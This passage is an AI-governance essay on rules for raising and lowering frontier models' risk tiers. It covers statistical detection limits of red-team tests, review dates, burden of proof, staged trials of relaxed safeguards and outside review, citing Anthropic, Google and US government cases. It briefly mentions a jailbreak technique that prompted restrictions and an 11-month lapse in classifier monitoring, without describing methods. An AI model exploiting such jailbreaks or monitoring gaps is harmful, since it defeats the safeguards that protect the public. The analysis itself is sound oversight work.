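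Tests of safeguards have a different weakness, which is that they can miss real improvements. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares a model that gives unsafe answers 1% of the time with an improved one that does so half as often. In simulations, eight well-known test suites had a 15% to 59% chance of detecting the improvement. Reaching an 80% chance would take about 3,700 prompts for each model.

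It is easier to show that a model's rate of unsafe answers is below a fixed limit than to show that the rate has halved. If a model gives no unsafe answers to 400 suitable prompts, its rate on such prompts is probably below 0.75%, by the same 3/N rule as for laboratory accidents. An exit criterion for safeguards should therefore be a fixed limit, such as "below 1%", rather than "half of last year's rate".

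### Raise at once and set a date for review

These problems suggest a rule with six parts. Under the first, a company provisionally raises a model's tier as soon as one credible result reaches the threshold, or when the company can't rule out that the model has reached it. The company doesn't have to declare the model dangerous, so it should be less reluctant to raise the tier.

This rule will raise some models' tiers needlessly. If 5% of quarterly readings for safe models are too high by chance, a company with ten such models can expect two false alarms a year. The company also has to prepare the stronger safeguards before it needs them, as Anthropic did with ASL-3. If its quick tests can no longer rule out the higher tier, nearly every new model will start there.

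Each raise should therefore come with a review date. By that date, the company must publish either a case for lowering the tier or its reasons for keeping it. If it misses the date, the higher tier stays in place, because a raise that expired by default would let the company lower the tier by doing nothing.

Reviews take staff time and can become a formality, like the American terrorism bulletins that repeated the same summary. The rule could make this less likely by requiring each review to state what evidence would justify a lower tier and who is collecting it. If nobody is collecting it, the company should explain why waiting is still useful.

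The right interval between reviews depends on the hazard. It might be a month for hacking but much longer for biology. Reviews don't have to slow the rule down much. With half-yearly reviews after the first raise, the invented company would review the tier in quarters 4, 6 and 8, and Rule B's two low readings would still bring it down in quarter 8. A company that finds a plain error in the original test should be able to ask for a review sooner.

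### Make the company argue for the lower tier

To lower the tier, the company should have to show that the model is below the threshold. A lack of recent high results would not be enough. Anthropic's older policy set a similar standard for keeping a model at ASL-2. Passages quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) show that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer also had to send their decision, the underlying report and any feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. A company could easily require at least that step before lowering a tier.

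The case should rest on tests without safeguards, run with enough computing power that more would hardly help. McFadyen and colleagues treat a score as levelling off when ten times as many tokens would add less than one percentage point. A low score could be counted only if it meets that condition, though a different set of tools might still raise it. The case should also include evidence that doesn't share the main test's weaknesses. To find out the most a model can do, *Open-World Evaluations* recommends a few long, realistic attempts in which people help it past incidental obstacles, such as a broken website.

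A company shouldn't benefit from testing less. Mehta proposes counting the hours that experts spend attacking a model, giving more weight to independent testers and to those with deeper access. In Mehta's illustrative figures, an hour with full access to the model's internals counts as 1 and an hour through the public interface as 0.2. A low total would lead to stricter controls. Hours are still a crude measure, because testers can spend many of them repeating attacks that have already failed.

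The burden of proof is the hardest setting to choose. Of the two standards calculated earlier, about 2 to 1 seems reasonable for relaxing a classifier, and something much closer to 95 to 1 for publishing a model's weights.

A demanding standard can also make a tier permanent. The trial with 153 novices, for example, was far too small to reach 95 to 1. If no study a company could realistically run would meet the standard, the rule is in practice the same as Rule D, and whoever writes it should say so openly.

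### Lower one step at a time, on trial

Lowering a tier in equal steps can lead to a greater expected loss than lowering it all at once. Suppose a model has a 4% chance of being dangerous, and any danger would become apparent within three months of relaxing its safeguards. Relaxing everything at once has an expected loss of 0.8, a 4% chance of losing 20. Relaxing a quarter of the protection every three months has an expected loss of 1.64, mostly because a safe model keeps needless safeguards for longer.

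Loosening safeguards in steps works better if the company starts with those that cause the most inconvenience for the least protection. Anthropic seems to have done something like this in August 2026. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives. It continued to block subjects such as virology and toxicology, which are useful for both medicine and weapons.

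Suppose the first step ends 85% of the needless blocking and gives up 10% of the protection (an invented figure), and the rest follows a quarter later. The expected loss is then only about 0.22. But a small first step also gives the company less chance to notice a problem, so the danger may take longer than a quarter to appear.

A company can also widen access in steps. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates the harm a model could add as the number of attacks, times their chance of success, times the harm each success does. It then adjusts the result for how people get the model, counting public access as 1, restricted access as less, and downloadable weights potentially as more. If vetted users count as 0.1, a trial with them would carry a tenth of the added harm of public access. These factors are rough assumptions, though, and a company could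 easily choose a convenient one.

Each step could begin as a trial. The company might relax a safeguard for three months while recording what the safeguard would have blocked. It would decide in advance which signs should end the trial, such as a new jailbreak or a successful test by outside experts. If one of them appeared, the company would restore the safeguard automatically and investigate afterwards.

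*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* describes a slower response. When new evidence raises the estimated risk, its hypothetical developer has a one-month grace period to improve the safeguards or consult others, and may restrict access if the risk stays high. With the values used here, a month of under-protection causes a loss of nearly 7, while a month of unnecessary safeguards causes a loss of about 0.3. Restoring the safeguard first therefore leads to a smaller expected loss unless more than 95% of alarms are false. Customers would face some sudden interruptions, and the safeguard could switch on and off repeatedly. To limit this switching, the rule could require the company to wait twice as long before each new trial.

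The US government eased its June 2026 restrictions on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in a similar way. After about two weeks, it let Anthropic supply Mythos to some "trusted" American firms, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). Both models were available again by 1 July. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier in Fable 5 blocked the jailbreak technique that had prompted the restrictions in over 99% of cases.

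An outside authority can therefore restrict a model quickly and ease the restriction in stages. But this case involved a specific fault that Anthropic could repair, which makes it much easier to define when to lift the restriction. Blocking one technique is also little evidence that the next one will fail.

Trials depend on monitoring, which can fail for a long time. A week after the report on Fable 5, Constantin wrote that Anthropic had disclosed an 11-month gap in which its bioweapon classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. The company also downgraded a verdict it had reached in February. Before a trial starts, somebody should check that the monitoring works, for example by sending test requests that it ought to catch. Even if it works, three months without an incident are weak evidence against a rare catastrophe. Trials are also useless for irreversible steps such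 as publishing a model's weights.

### Who should decide?

A company should be free to raise a tier on its own, because delay can do harm and the company has little reason to raise one needlessly. But it does have a reason to lower one, and Williams and Freund warn that Anthropic will be "grading its own homework" under its current policy. Anthropic itself thinks it would probably be best in the long term for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

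Under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers receive a Risk Report within a week of the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receiving it, and the company asks for their comments within 30 days. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer may have already decided by then. Anthropic says it will try to work towards finishing outside reviews before the board and the trust do theirs. Outside review should come before any decision to lower a tier, because a month's delay in lowering one usually does little harm.

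It is less clear who could do this job. Mehta suggests two American government bodies, the Bureau of Industry and Security and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but acknowledges that neither has the power to require the necessary reports. Anthropic says no well-established organisations do this kind of review. Williams and Freund reply that the company could help create such organisations by committing to work with them.

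An outside body would also need a common way to measure risk. Anterola and colleagues propose minimum thresholds for every company, with a shared measurement procedure that outsiders can audit. Their method produces estimates for hacking, though it relies on many assumed values. For biology, they find the evidence too thin to support a number, so an outside body would have to judge a company's arguments rather than check a score. Any official thresholds would need regular revision. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party audits of leading companies, argues that the definition of which developers need auditing also needs regular revision.

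An outside decision-maker may also be too cautious. It doesn't pay for the safeguards but would get much of the blame for lowering a tier too early, like the officials who ran the American threat levels. It should therefore have to answer each request to lower a tier by a fixed date and publish its reasons. If it misses the date, the tier should stay where it is, but the company should be able to take its case to another reviewer. This arrangement takes time and money and requires the company to share confidential details with outsiders, so it would be excessive for small changes to a classifier.

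### What others have proposed

Nobody seems to have published a complete rule of this kind for AI tiers. Mehta's plan comes closest, but Mehta designed it for models that companies use internally.

One part of Mehta's plan could relax controls too easily. It measures a model's potential for harm by multiplying the computing power used to train it by scores for its autonomy and reach. Both scores are relative to the leading systems, so an unchanged model's result can fall when a rival releases a more autonomous one. As under the AI Act, being overtaken doesn't make the older model safer. The Frontier Model Forum warns that baselines that move with the industry may allow "risk creep". It also says fixed baselines could hold back careful companies while others proceed with weaker safeguards.

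Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a different way to handle a false alarm. If a model reaches an alert threshold but a closer look finds that it is still far from the critical level and its risks are acceptable, the company may move the threshold. This makes sense if the old threshold was too sensitive. But a new threshold could also apply to later models, whereas a successful case for one model would leave the threshold unchanged for the next.

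### The case for something simpler

The strongest argument against the six-part rule is that a much simpler one can do as well. A single threshold of 45 for both raising and lowering the tier costs only 2 on the invented readings, less than Rule B, and the cost is the same if the fourth reading is missing. It works because 45 is low enough to keep the tier up throughout the dangerous quarters, and the readings don't stay near 45. If they had stayed between 43 and 47 for a year, the tier could have changed every quarter.

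A symmetric rule is also easier to explain. It treats two models with the same evidence alike, and it gives developers less reason to avoid the higher tier than a rule that makes leaving difficult. For safeguards that are easy to switch on and off, such as a classifier's list of blocked topics, these advantages may well outweigh the drawbacks of a model occasionally flipping between tiers. But they don't justify relaxing the protection of a model's weights after one low reading, because a theft while protection is relaxed can't be undone.

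Others might prefer judgement to a fixed rule. Experienced staff can weigh a surprising result, a flawed test and a new defence together, while a rule covers only what its writers foresaw. Williams and Freund, discussing Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause, conclude that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave promises in place that it won't keep.

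But AI companies already use judgement to decide when to lower tiers, and outsiders can't tell whether they have ever seriously considered lowering a particular model's tier.

Mehta would copy a compromise that bank regulators call "guided discretion". They publish a standard indicator and have to explain their decision in relation to it, but they aren't bound by it. An AI regime could fix who decides, by what date and what happens if they don't, but let them judge how to weigh the evidence. In biology, where nobody can yet defend a numerical threshold, a rule probably can't specify much more than that.
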